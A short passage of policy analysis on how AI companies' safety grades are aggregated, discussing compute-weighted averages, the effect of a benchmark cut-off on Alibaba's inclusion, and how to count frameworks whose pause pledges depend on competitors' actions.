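The industry's average grade is higher when companies are weighted by computing power, because those with the most computing power mostly have higher grades. This is mildly reassuring, since those companies tend to build the largest models, but a company with a tenth of their computing power can still release a dangerous model.

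The last two rows show how much a cut-off can affect the result. Alibaba's best model scored 153.2 and missed the 8-point limit by a tenth of a point. Epoch AI's error range for that score is about 151 to 160, so it is unclear whether Alibaba belongs in the group, yet including it lowers the minimum from a D+ to a D-. Raters who use a cut-off should publish the results on both sides of it.

Raters could also count the companies whose frameworks let them weaken their safety pledges depending on what competitors do. Three of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades have such a clause: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But this count would make the other six look better than they are, because four of them have no framework and so have no written pledge to weaken.

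Three separate counts would avoid this: how many companies promise to pause whatever their rivals do, how many promise to pause only if rivals meet some condition, and how many make no promise to pause. The first count is the most important because, if it falls to zero, every remaining promise may depend on another company acting first.
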